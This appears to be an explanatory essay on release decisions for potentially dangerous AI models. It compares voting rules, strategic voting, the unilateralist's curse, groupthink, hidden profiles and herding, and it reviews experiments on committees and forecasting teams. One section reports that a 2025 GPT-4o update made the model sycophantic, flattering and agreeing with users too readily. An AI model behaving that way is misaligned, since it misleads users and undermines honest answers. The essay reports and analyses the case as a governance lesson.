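The same calculation applies when an official and a panel must both agree to a release. If the official is as accurate as each of the five judges and the panel decides by majority, 1.2% of dangerous models get through and 24.6% of safe ones are held back. The loss is 0.29, about the same as for the panel alone with a four-vote rule. If the same six people voted as equals and four votes were required, the loss would be only 0.18. The joint arrangement does worse because the official's mistaken objection alone can stop a safe model. It makes more sense if the official has better evidence than the panel, or if the company doubts that the panel is independent.

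### Strategic voting

All of these figures are based on the assumption that members vote according to their own reading of the evidence. Sah and Stiglitz show that, under their assumptions, a member has no reason to vote against that reading, but their proof does not cover a member who votes the same way whatever the evidence shows. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) argue that requiring unanimity gives jurors a reason to vote this way.

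Suppose the same five judges face a cost ratio of 100, release needs all five votes, and one judge reads the evidence as a sign of danger. That judge's vote affects the outcome only if the other four vote for release. If those four voted honestly, there are four favourable readings and one unfavourable one, and the odds of safety are 1,216 to 1. Those odds exceed the cost ratio, so the judge should ignore the warning and vote for release. But the other judges can reason the same way, and if everyone did, a unanimous vote would give no information about whether the model is safe.

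Feddersen and Pesendorfer look for an equilibrium, a pattern of voting in which no member could do better by voting differently. In the five judges' equilibrium, those with a favourable reading always vote for release, and those with an unfavourable one do so about a quarter of the time. Compared with honest voting, the wrongful release rate rises from 0.03% to 0.98%, and the wrongful hold rate falls from 67.2% to 55.9%. The expected loss falls slightly, from 0.64 to 0.58, but both error rates are now higher than under the four-vote rule, which at this cost ratio gives nobody a reason to vote dishonestly. Unanimity is therefore worse than the four-vote rule even at preventing wrongful releases, its main purpose.

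Enlarging the panel makes this worse. With 12 such members, the wrongful release rate is 1.4% and the wrongful hold rate is 61%. In a larger panel, an objector must imagine more favourable readings, which weakens the case for objecting. In the jury setting, the chance of convicting an innocent defendant under unanimity does not approach zero as the jury grows, a result that *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg* calls the "Jury Paradox". Even so, strategic members under unanimity in the five-judge example release a far smaller share of dangerous models than the 5.8% that an honest majority would.

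The argument assumes that members share the same goal, know how accurate their colleagues are, work out when their own vote matters, and vote without first telling each other what they have seen. It also treats every failure to convict as an acquittal, but in 49 American states a jury in a serious criminal case must be unanimous to acquit as well as to convict. Povilonis (2026) calls this rule "symmetrical unanimity" in *Nonunanimous Acquittals*. If the jurors disagree, the result is a mistrial, and prosecutors can usually try the case again.

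Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added mistrials to the model and, separately, communication among jurors. With either change, he found that honest voting is an equilibrium under fairly general conditions and that unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule. An objection does less harm when it leads to a mistrial, because the case is sent back instead of a probably guilty person going free. Communication lets jurors learn what the others have seen, so they don't have to infer it by assuming that their own vote is decisive.

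A release panel could adopt the same safeguard by treating disagreement as a reason for more testing rather than a final hold. Its members will also usually talk before voting. If the five judges shared their readings honestly and agreed on the cost ratio, they would all support release whenever at least four readings were favourable, so requiring unanimity would give the same results as requiring four votes. A member who put the cost ratio at 2,000 would break that agreement by supporting release only if all five readings were favourable. In Chen's *Judging the Jury Vote* (2002), Feddersen said that requiring unanimity did not seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought.

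Experiments support only part of the 1998 argument. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) found that laboratory juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, the opposite of what Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicted. A model in which people tend to choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes could explain the results. Such mistakes matter greatly under unanimity because one stray vote to acquit prevents a conviction. The experiment suggests that requiring unanimity does protect against wrongful convictions, as intended, but it does not show that this protection is worth the additional wrongful acquittals.

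A panel can give each member a veto that is separate from the vote. A member with doubts can then vote against a release and save the veto for a case in which no number of favourable votes would be persuasive. *Get Rid of Unanimity Rule* (Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe, 2018) shows that majority rule with a veto for each member is better for at least some members than the usual unanimity rules, and worse for none. In an article for the World Economic Forum (2015), the three economists reported that their laboratory experiments strongly supported a rule of this kind. On a release panel, it would preserve the information in a 4–1 vote, which would count only as a failure to agree under ordinary unanimity.

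A unanimous vote can deserve less trust than a divided one when someone may have captured the panel. *When Consensus Acquits* considers courts whose judges may have been captured, such as by bribes or threats, and points out that an honest court and a captured one look most alike when everyone votes to convict. It cites the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, as one that acquitted a defendant whom all its judges had condemned. Suppose that one release panel in ten is controlled by a manager who makes all five members vote for release. The odds that the model is safe are then 75 to 1 after a 5–0 vote, but 1,216 to 1 after a 4–1 vote. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as bad as withholding a safe one, an official who can't tell which panels are independent should follow the divided recommendation and reject the unanimous one.

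### When several developers can release

When several developers have models with the same dangerous capability and none of them can stop the others from releasing, the effect is the same as a panel rule that allows release on a single vote. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if each member of a group can take an action alone and acts on its own judgement, someone will take it more often than is best for everyone. They call this the unilateralist's curse. The result holds even if every member cares only about the common good. The most optimistic developer in effect decides for all of them, and is also the most likely to have underestimated the danger.

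If each developer clears a dangerous model 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 36% with two developers, 67.2% with five and 89.3% with ten. Better decisions inside each company reduce this risk, but by less than the company's own error rate would suggest. If each of five developers uses a five-member panel that requires four votes for release, each company releases only 0.7% of dangerous models, but the chance that at least one company releases a given model is 3.3%. If the panels decide by majority vote, that chance is 25.8%. Correlated errors weaken a panel, but across developers they lower the chance that at least one releases the model, because developers who make the same mistakes have fewer separate chances to make one.

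OpenAI's provision for lowering its requirements after another developer releases an equally dangerous model could also let one developer's optimistic judgement lead others to release. The provision is reasonable for a single company, because holding back its own model prevents less harm once the capability is available elsewhere. But if several companies adopt similar provisions, the first release will weaken the case for restraint at all the others.

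Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder may have paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less. A bidder who understands this bids lower, and a developer can make a similar correction. If one of the five developers clears its model but learns that the other four tested comparable models and held them back, the one favourable reading and four unfavourable ones put the probability that the model is dangerous at 77%, compared with 1.3% from the developer's own reading alone. The correction works only if the others held back because of what they found. If they were short of computing power or still fixing unrelated faults, their inaction is little evidence of danger.

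Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which would discourage members of a group from acting alone. The EA Forum's entry on the unilateralist's curse lists three ways to avoid it: a joint decision procedure, discussion before acting, and a norm of deferring to the group. If five developers agreed to release a model only when at least four of them considered it safe, the wrongful release rate would fall from 67.2% to 0.7%, as it does for a panel. However, they would have to share their evidence and keep to the agreement, and if only one developer recognised that its model was safe, it would have to hold the model back.

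That last drawback is the main point of dispute. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay critical of the principle, notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support conformity. The five-member example suggests why both sides could be right. When 5% of proposed actions are harmful and a harmful action is no worse than a missed good one, the loss per case is 0.03 if anyone can act and 0.06 under majority rule. When a harmful action is 100 times as bad as a missed good one, the losses are 3.36 and 0.34. A historical record made up mostly of ordinary disagreements, in which a mistake either way did moderate damage, would therefore favour people who acted alone, but it would be a poor guide to decisions about capabilities that could kill thousands.

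## How discussion changes a group's judgement

The calculations so far mostly assume that panel members judge separately, but real panels talk before they vote. Talking can bring out a fact that only one member knew, or expose a bad argument that several had accepted. It can also make members' errors more alike, so that nine people are equivalent to even fewer independent judges than before. The effect of discussion depends largely on whether members share their evidence or only their conclusions.

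### Groupthink and similar effects

In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), revised in 1982 as *Groupthink*, the Yale psychologist Irving Janis introduced the best-known theory of how discussion goes wrong. Groupthink, as he used the word, happens when members of a cohesive group want agreement so much that they stop appraising the alternatives realistically. His main examples were American foreign policy failures, such as the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961 and the escalation of the Vietnam War. He compared them with the Cuban missile crisis and the Marshall Plan, which he thought similar groups had handled well.

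Janis thought cohesion was the central condition for groupthink, but not enough to cause it alone. Groupthink is more likely if the group is cut off from outside advice, its members have similar backgrounds, it has no settled method for examining options, or its leader announces a preference early. Stress increases the risk further, especially when members see little hope of finding a better option than the leader's.

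Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members believe that the group is invulnerable and that its cause is moral. They explain away warnings and stereotype their opponents. They keep their doubts to themselves, take silence for agreement and put pressure on anyone who dissents. Self-appointed "mindguards" keep unwelcome information from the rest. The group then considers few alternatives, ignores new evidence about the risks of its choice, makes little use of experts and prepares no contingency plans.

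Groupthink is only one way a group can reach false agreement, though people often use the word for any bad decision by a group that agreed. *The Psychology of Groups*, a textbook from Maricopa Community Colleges, lists group polarisation as a separate danger. A group polarises when discussion moves its members further in the direction they already favoured. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found that French students who mildly approved of President de Gaulle approved of him more strongly after discussion, and that their mild dislike of Americans also grew. One explanation is that when a group leans one way, most of the new arguments its members hear support that side. Another is that people want to appear at least as committed as their colleagues.

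Polarisation can make a panel more extreme than any of its members. David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Daniel Kahneman (2000) asked more than 3,000 people to set damages in legal cases, first alone and then in mock juries of six. In 27% of the juries, the award was at least as high as the highest figure any member had favoured beforehand. On a release panel, the same effect could push mildly worried reviewers toward a hold or mildly reassured ones toward a release.

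In herding, people who vote or speak later follow those who went before, even if they are strangers who feel no loyalty to the group and want only the right answer. A group can also go wrong because its members talk mainly about what they all know and neglect what only one of them knows. This can happen even in a friendly discussion where nobody hides a doubt.

### The evidence for groupthink

Janis relied on case studies. Ramon Aldag, a management scholar who criticises treating groupthink as an established fact, writes in The Psychologist that Janis apparently considered experiments and surveys rather sterile. Janis knew how each case had ended, which is a problem because a historian who looks for suppressed doubts before a disaster will usually find some, but may never look for them before a success.

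Philip Tetlock tried to reduce this problem in 1979 by coding the public statements of leaders in Janis's cases. Leaders in the supposed groupthink cases described the issues more simply and praised their own side more, as Janis would have expected, but they did not stereotype their opponents more. Public statements are an imperfect guide to private meetings, because leaders who have chosen a risky policy have reason to make it sound simple.

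Laboratory tests gave weak support to the idea that cohesion harms a group's judgement. In 1977 Matie Flowers gave small teams a crisis to resolve and trained some leaders to state their own view early and others to invite discussion. Teams with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, but it made no difference whether the members knew each other. Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment also found that directive leaders reduced the number of options discussed. Contrary to Janis's prediction, members of cohesive teams withheld less information than members of less cohesive ones, perhaps because people find it easier to voice doubts among friends.

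Reviews of groupthink research describe few studies and mixed results. Montgomery College's *Groupthink* counts fewer than two dozen studies of the phenomenon between 1972 and 1998. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998) credits the theory mainly with stimulating useful research. *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research* (Turner and Pratkanis, 1998) examines how researchers responded to evidence that often failed to fit the original model. *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) reports that experimenters had adequately tested only a few of the model's 24 variables, with mixed results.

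The effect of a directive leader has better support than the theory as a whole. A release panel can therefore go wrong in this way even if its members barely know each other, for example if the chair opens the meeting by saying the model looks ready.

### What only one member knows

Garold Stasser and William Titus showed in 1985 that a group can miss its best option even without pressure to agree. They had groups of four students read about three imaginary candidates for student president and then choose one together. Candidate A was designed to be the best, with eight good points and four bad ones, while the other two each had four good and four bad.

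In some groups, every student read all the information. Of these students, 67% preferred A before the discussion, and 83% of their groups chose A. In the other groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. Stasser and Titus also divided the rivals' bad points among the members, so that the rivals looked better than they were. Together, the four students in each of these groups still had the same information as the fully informed groups. About a quarter of the students in these groups preferred A at the start, and 18% of the groups chose A after discussion.

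Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile, because the best option is visible only to someone who puts the pieces together. A release panel of three could face one like this:

| Member | Reassuring findings | Warning signs | Member's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity specialist | The same 4 | 2 of their own | Release |
| Biology specialist | The same 4 | 2 of their own | Release |
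| Safeguards specialist | The same 4 | 2 of their own | Release |
| All three together | 4 | 6 | Hold |

If every finding carries equal weight, the panel should hold the model back, but a vote without discussion would be 3–0 for release. Discussion could correct this, but the reassuring findings are more likely to come up. Under a formula that Stasser and Titus published in 1987, the chance that someone mentions a fact is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of people who know it and p is each person's chance of mentioning it. If p is 30%, each reassuring finding, which all three members know, has a 65.7% chance of coming up, while each warning sign, which only one member knows, has a 30% chance.

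Each specialist will therefore hear, on average, 1.2 of the four warning signs that colleagues hold, and will end with 3.2 warnings against four reassurances. A specialist would have to hear at least three of the four to change sides, and the chance of that is 8.4%. Adding more members who have read the same reassuring report makes the imbalance worse. A reassuring finding that nine people know has a 96% chance of coming up, while a warning that only one person knows still has a 30% chance.

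Groups' tendency to discuss what everyone already knows is one of the better established findings in research on groups. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more of the information that everyone had than of the information that only one member had, by about two standard deviations. When the information needed to find the best answer was split among members (a "hidden profile"), groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups did better when they brought up more of what only one member knew. Whether they met in person or through a computer made no difference.

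Tobias Greitemeyer and Stefan Schulz-Hardt (2003) found that many people given a full record of a group's information still kept to their first preference, because they judged facts that supported it to be more important and more credible. But in a 2006 study by Schulz-Hardt and colleagues, groups whose members began with different preferences solved hidden profiles more often than groups that began in agreement, even when nobody had at first preferred the right answer.

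The experimenters designed these studies so that the unshared facts contradicted the shared ones. If a specialist's private evidence agrees with the common report, overlooking it does little harm. Nobody knows how often release panels face hidden profiles, but a company that divides its testing by subject, as OpenAI did in 2026, creates the conditions for them.

### Voting in turn

Judges can herd even when none of them is timid or careless. Suppose that nine judges, each right 80% of the time and wanting only to be right, vote one after another on whether to release a model that is as likely to be safe as dangerous. If the first two vote for release, the odds of safety are 16 to 1, by the same arithmetic as for the five judges earlier, and an unfavourable reading by the third judge would only lower them to 4 to 1. The third judge therefore votes for release whatever the reading. The fourth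 judge learns nothing from that vote, so the fourth and all later judges are in the same position as the third.

The first two judges agree 68% of the time, and the vote is then always 9–0. These unanimous votes are wrong 5.9% of the time because they reflect only the first two judges' evidence. Overall, the majority is right 94% of the time if judges follow their own reading when it exactly balances the earlier votes. It would be right 98% of the time if all nine voted at once.

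Members of FDA advisory committees used to vote one at a time as the chair went round the table, often explaining their votes as they cast them. In the summer of 2007 the FDA switched to simultaneous voting, at first often by show of hands and later by electronic buttons, with members explaining their votes afterwards. The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gave as a reason the risk of "momentum", in which earlier votes influence later ones. It also told chairs to draw out every member's views before the vote, and rejected secret ballots because the public should know which expert holds which opinion.

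Newham and Midjord (2021), in *Do Expert Panelists Herd?*, used the switch to measure herding. They collected 10,466 votes on 813 questions from 1996 to 2014. Committees were unanimous on 48% of questions when members voted in sequence and 29% when they voted simultaneously. This drop alone doesn't prove herding, because the questions could have become harder. So they built a model in which some members vote only on their own reading of the evidence and others also consider earlier votes. They used the order of votes within each meeting to estimate how common the second type is, and the simultaneous votes to see how members behave when they have nobody to follow.

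They estimate that about half of the members took earlier votes into account, but that only about 9% of sequential votes were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted the other way without seeing the earlier votes. The second figure is much lower because earlier votes usually matched the member's own reading. In their simulations, with both answers equally likely beforehand, this herding raised the share of unanimous results from 9% to 25%. Temporary members, whom the FDA brings in for particular meetings, were more likely than regular members to take earlier votes into account (55% against 38%).

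Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees*, argue that people have misunderstood the reform. It ended voting aloud as well as voting in turn. Voting aloud had let members change the question as they answered it. When a committee considered in February 2005 whether the painkiller Vioxx could return to the market, the 17 votes counted in favour included one from a member who said "Yes, but only for children" and one from a member who wanted a lower dose. After the reform, abstentions rose from 0.5% to 4.1% of votes, perhaps because members who would once have given a qualified yes could no longer do so and abstained instead.

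Urfalino and Costa (2015) used a smaller sample in *Secret-Public Voting in FDA Advisory Committees*. In it, unanimity fell only from 45% of 38 questions to 36% of 83, a difference that chance could easily produce. The share of questions on which at least 75% of votes went the same way hardly changed. Urfalino and Costa still hold that observers have underestimated the effect of ending oral votes.

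*Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior*, a study of one FDA device panel, found that members who spoke later were more likely to be in the minority, whether the panel voted in turn or all at once. This is not what one would expect if members were herding, but the study excluded unanimous votes, so it would have missed any cases in which herding led every member to vote the same way.

In *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a study of 563 FDA meetings from 1999 to 2016, Tian Heong Chan and Panos Markou offer another explanation for the fall in unanimity. Members who will hear colleagues explain their votes before casting their own have less reason to question them during the discussion. Under simultaneous voting, the discussion is their only chance to learn what colleagues think before voting. After the switch to simultaneous voting, members addressed more of their questions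 to each other (9.9%, up from 8.0%), divided the speaking time more equally and covered a wider range of topics, as measured by how much the words in each transcript varied in meaning. Chan and Markou estimate that wider discussion accounts for a little over half of the fall in unanimity. Newham and Midjord's model does not include this effect, so their estimate of herding may include some of it.

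Committees may also have given better advice after the switch. Among drugs that a committee recommended and the FDA approved, the share later withdrawn for safety or lack of effect fell from 6 of 70 to 5 of 145. Among those approved without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious warning, the share that later received one fell from 14 of 43 to 6 of 68. The 11 withdrawals are too few to show much, but the fall in new boxed warnings remained after Chan and Markou adjusted for newer drugs having been on sale for less time. Every committee switched at once, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules over the same period.

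### The Challenger launch

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because rubber seals, called O-rings, had failed in the cold. The evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their reasoning by telephone. Thiokol's team asked for a private discussion, in which a senior manager told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. Four managers then changed the recommendation to launch, without asking the engineers to vote. The NASA officials who made the final decision never heard of the dispute.

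Gregory Moorhead, Richard Ference and Chris Neck (1991) attribute the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger to groupthink. They point to pressure on dissenters, confidence from 24 successful flights, and managers who kept the engineers' objection from their superiors. In 1989, Esser and a colleague coded statements from the official inquiry and found a number of the symptoms of groupthink, but little evidence that the group was cohesive.

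In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan rejected groupthink as an explanation. Thirty-four people at three sites took part under formal procedures, and they argued openly. Vaughan traced the decision to the preceding years, when engineers and managers had repeatedly found damage to the seals, analysed it and officially accepted it as a tolerable risk. She called this the normalisation of deviance. By 1986, anyone objecting needed numbers strong enough to outweigh a long record of approvals. The engineers' numbers looked inconsistent because seals had been damaged on a flight at 75°F as well as on the coldest one.

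The full record was much less ambiguous. According to the official inquiry, all four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above. Nobody presented the undamaged flights that evening, although the organisations had the data. Vaughan's account better explains why a sound warning looked weak to experienced people. The groupthink reading explains more about the private discussion, after which the recommendation changed without any new evidence.

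If Vaughan is right, a single official from the same organisation would probably have done no better, because they would have read the same approvals and accepted the same level of damage. Someone who hadn't taken part in the earlier decisions might have asked why NASA tolerated any damage at all.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI faced a much less serious conflict between experts and accepted measures when it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the company withdrew the update three days later and described the launch as "the wrong call".

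OpenAI explained that its automated evaluations had generally looked good and that a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation for it. Willison (2025), a software developer, thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the metrics over the testers. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, is more sympathetic, noting that OpenAI checks hundreds of signals before a release and that relying on an impression feels risky.

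The favourable signals were weaker evidence than their number suggested. People often like flattery, so the fault the testers had sensed could itself raise the scores from user trials. Such scores share the same error, like the judgements of panel members who have read the same misleading report, so adding more scores would not have revealed the problem.

Whether testers should prevail depends on how often they have similar doubts about models that turn out to be fine, a figure OpenAI did not give. If they doubt half of the good models, a doubt can at most double the odds that something is wrong, but it can multiply those odds by up to twenty if they doubt only one good model in twenty.

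The case doesn't show groupthink either. OpenAI described weighing two kinds of evidence, and gave no sign that anyone had suppressed a doubt or that a close-knit group had wanted agreement. If the people who decided knew what the testers had said, it also wasn't a hidden profile, because they had the warning but gave it too little weight.

### When discussion helps

Discussion works best when one member can show the others that an answer is right. In 1998 David Moshman and Molly Geil gave a logic puzzle to students working alone or in groups. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the students had to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4. The right answer is E and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Of the students working alone, 9% got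 it right, compared with 75% of the groups.

Some questions that a release panel faces resemble this puzzle. If one member says that a safeguard fails and shows how to get past it, the others have little left to debate. No member can prove in this way whether the remaining risk is acceptable, so confidence and rank can have more influence on that judgement. Experiments that compare committees with individuals on harder judgements have more mixed results.

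Questioning the people who present the evidence can also improve a group's judgement. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, modelled how FDA committees learned from the answers of drug companies and FDA staff in meetings between 2007 and 2020. They estimate that cutting the time for these questions would generally make the committees' recommendations considerably less accurate. Their model assumes that members have no private information, so it measures the value of questioning companies and staff but does not measure whether members learn from each other.

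Joaquin Navajas and colleagues (2018) tested the effect of discussion directly in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. They asked 5,180 people at an event in Buenos Aires to estimate quantities such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. People first answered alone, then formed groups of five, which discussed some of the questions for about a minute each and tried to agree on an answer. The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of the thousands of individual answers.

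Averaging alone cannot explain how twenty people in four groups beat the average of thousands of estimates. Almost the only error left in an average of so many estimates is the bias that people share, so talking must have reduced that bias. Because the groups did not talk to each other, the mistakes each made in discussion could still partly cancel when the researchers averaged their answers.

Exchanging estimates without reasons works less well. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues with 144 students, people who saw each other's estimates moved closer together, but the group's average did not become reliably more accurate. People in Navajas's groups could give reasons, such as how many storeys a building has and how tall each storey is, so someone with a poor estimate could learn why it was poor. But they were strangers answering trivia questions with no boss present, and a release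 panel appointed by the chief executive might not talk so freely.

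## Experiments that set committees against individuals

Economists and psychologists have compared groups with individuals by giving both the same problem and scoring their answers. The result depends heavily on which individual the group is compared with. A group may do better than its average member but worse than its best one. It may also do no better than the pooled answers of people who never met. Kämmer (2017) notes that social psychologists have long studied this kind of pooling under the name "statisticized groups".

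Which comparison matters depends on how the company would otherwise decide. If it would pick an official more or less at random from its qualified staff, a panel only has to beat its average member. If it can tell who judges best, the panel has to beat that person. If an official could collect separate written opinions and combine them, the panel has to beat the combined opinions to justify its meetings.

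### Setting interest rates

Alan Blinder's time as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve left him thinking that committees were slow to act. He and John Morgan tested this on students in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan 2000, published in a journal in 2005). In their simpler experiment, 100 students, mostly from Princeton, drew balls from a computerised urn that began half red and half blue. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and the students had to say which. They gained 60 points for the right answer, lost one point for each draw they were early or late, and typically earned about $15. Each student played alone, then in a group of five that could talk freely, then alone again.

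Groups named the right colour 89.3% of the time, compared with 84.3% for individuals. Their scores averaged 86.8 out of 100, compared with 83.7.

In the other experiment, students who had taken macroeconomics set the interest rate of a simulated economy for 20 quarters, trying to hold unemployment at 5% and inflation at 2%. Their pay, about $21 or $22, depended on how close they stayed to the targets. Demand rose or fell permanently at some point in the first ten quarters, and random noise made the change hard to see. Groups scored 88.3, compared with 85.3 for individuals. Groups' first change to the interest rate was in the wrong direction 9.5% of the time, compared with 15.7% for individuals.

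Blinder and Morgan measured speed by how much evidence people wanted before acting, and found no statistically significant difference between groups and individuals. Groups guessed an average of 6.6 draws after the urn changed, and individuals 6.4. In the simulated economy, groups reacted after 2.3 quarters and individuals after 2.45. Blinder and Morgan did not time the urn sessions systematically, but were "quite certain that group decisions took longer on the clock". By analogy, a release panel might need no more test results than a single official and still take longer to decide.

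Requiring unanimity instead of a majority also made little difference. In the urn game, groups were right 89.2% of the time under majority rule and 89.5% under unanimity. Once three or four students agreed, the rest usually joined them at once. The voting rule made a large difference in the earlier calculations because the judges voted without talking, whereas these students saw the same evidence, wanted the same thing and could discuss it.

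Blinder and Morgan tested whether groups were simply following their best player. In the urn game, only four of the 100 students had solo scores that stood out statistically, about as many as chance would produce, so there was hardly a best player to follow. In the simulated economy, 15 did, but the best player's solo score still predicted the group's score poorly. A company cannot gain much by looking for an excellent judge if judges differ mostly by luck.

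### The average member and the best one

In *Committees Versus Individuals* (2005), Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot ran a similar game for the Bank of England, where a committee had taken over setting interest rates from a single minister in 1997. They recruited 170 students at the London School of Economics and put them in groups of five. The students received £10 plus up to £10 more for accuracy, and could win £100 prizes. Each committee member entered a rate and the computer applied the median, so members did not have to agree.

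Committees scored 68 on average and individuals 41. The scoring was harsher than in Blinder and Morgan's game, so the sizes of the two gaps are not comparable, but the committees' lead varies greatly with the standard of comparison:

| The committee's score of 68 compared with | Score alone | Committee's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Average member, all solo rounds | 41 | 27 |
| Average member, last four solo rounds | 51 | 17 |
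| Middle-ranked member, last four solo rounds | 55 | 13 |
| Best member, all solo rounds | 65 | 3 |

The figure of 41 includes the students' first attempts and some disastrous rounds. Practice narrowed the gap, and the median vote protected committees from one or two bad players. The committees' three-point lead over their best member was only weakly significant, and they had no lead over whoever did best in the last four rounds. Lombardelli and colleagues still favour committees, because it is hard to know in advance who the best member will be.

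Individuals also tended to overreact. Of those playing alone, 92% moved the interest rate around more than a near-optimal rule would have, compared with 9% of committees.

Committees did not score higher when their members could talk. Members could discuss the decision in half of their rounds together, and could only see each other's votes in the rest. They scored 67 with discussion and 69 without, a difference that could easily be chance. They seem to have learned as much from watching each other's votes as from talking. Earlier trials with Bank of England staff had given a different result, and Lombardelli and colleagues expect discussion to be more useful in real policymaking, where the problems are more complex.

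### Adding a leader

Real committees usually have someone in charge, so Blinder and Morgan (2008), in *Leadership in Groups*, repeated the interest-rate experiment with and without group leaders. They tested 252 Berkeley students in groups of four or eight. Groups again scored higher than individuals, by 86.6 to 81.1, and again took no longer to react to the change in demand. The individual score combines rounds from before and after group play. In the later rounds, students averaged about 85 alone, less than two points behind the groups. Someone who has practised the task and worked on it with others may judge almost as well alone as a committee.

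Groups of eight scored 1.3 points higher than groups of four after adjustment for members' ability, mainly because the larger groups changed the interest rate less often.

The leader was the student with the highest score in the first solo rounds. Leaders announced the group's decision, broke ties and earned double. Groups with leaders scored 0.8 points lower than groups without them, or 0.2 points lower after the adjustment for ability. Neither difference was statistically significant. Yet the leaders had outscored the others in their groups by an average of 10.8 points. Based on the published averages, leaders appear to have scored about 86 alone, roughly the same as the groups they later led. Some of that score was probably luck, since Blinder and Morgan chose the leaders for it, but the leaders had also had less practice at that point than when they led a group.

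The leaders had little power because ties were rare and a leader could not overrule a majority. The experiment therefore compares committees with and without a chair, and it gives no direct evidence about an official who decides after hearing a panel's advice. Blinder and Morgan suggest that leadership might matter more in a crisis, or when members disagree about their goals.

### Forecasting in teams

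The Good Judgment Project tested teams on forecasting real events. It was one of five university research groups in a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began sponsoring in 2011. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the tournament's first two years. Volunteers with at least a bachelor's degree gave probabilities for 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. They received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second, regardless of accuracy, but public rankings gave them a reason to be accurate.

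Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some people to work alone, some to work alone while seeing how others' forecasts were distributed, and some to discuss the questions online in teams of up to 25. They measured error by the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and what happened. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Someone who gave an event a 90% chance scored 0.02 if it happened and 1.62 if it didn't. In the first year, people without training in probability had these average scores on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

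| How people worked | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| In a team | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

Most of the benefit came from being in a team, where members shared news articles and explained their reasoning. Very little came from seeing other people's numbers. This differs from the London result, perhaps because the London students all had the same information, while a forecaster could find an article that nobody else had read.

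Each team member gave their own forecast rather than a joint one, so the table compares people who consult others with people who don't. The results support an official who talks to well-informed colleagues as much as they support a panel with a binding vote. Team members were also trained to work together, which may account for some of their advantage.

A later reanalysis, *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting*, disputes the finding. It used a statistical model to estimate each person's underlying forecasting ability, and found that controlling for other variables greatly reduced, removed or in some cases reversed the effect of teams. Mellers and colleagues had found that teams kept their advantage after adjustments for when people first made a forecast and how often they updated it. Both results could be right if teams change how people forecast without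 improving their underlying ability. An organisation that only wants better forecasts would then still benefit from teams, but it should not expect their members to have become better judges.

Teams can also be more confident than individuals when they are wrong. On one question, forecasters estimated the chance of a lethal confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started at about 20% and lowered their estimates as the months passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams had an average Brier score of 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. One case is weak evidence, but a panel judging rare disasters could make the same kind of error.

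In the second year, Mellers and colleagues put the 60 best forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into teams of 12. They averaged 0.19 in the middle two weeks of a question, compared with 0.28 for trained members of ordinary teams. No matching group of top forecasters worked alone, so the experiment can't separate the effects of talent and teamwork. Samotin, Roberts and colleagues addressed this kind of problem in *What makes foreign policy teams tick* by comparing people just above and just below a cut-off, who should be nearly alike in ability. They found that teamwork had effects of its own.

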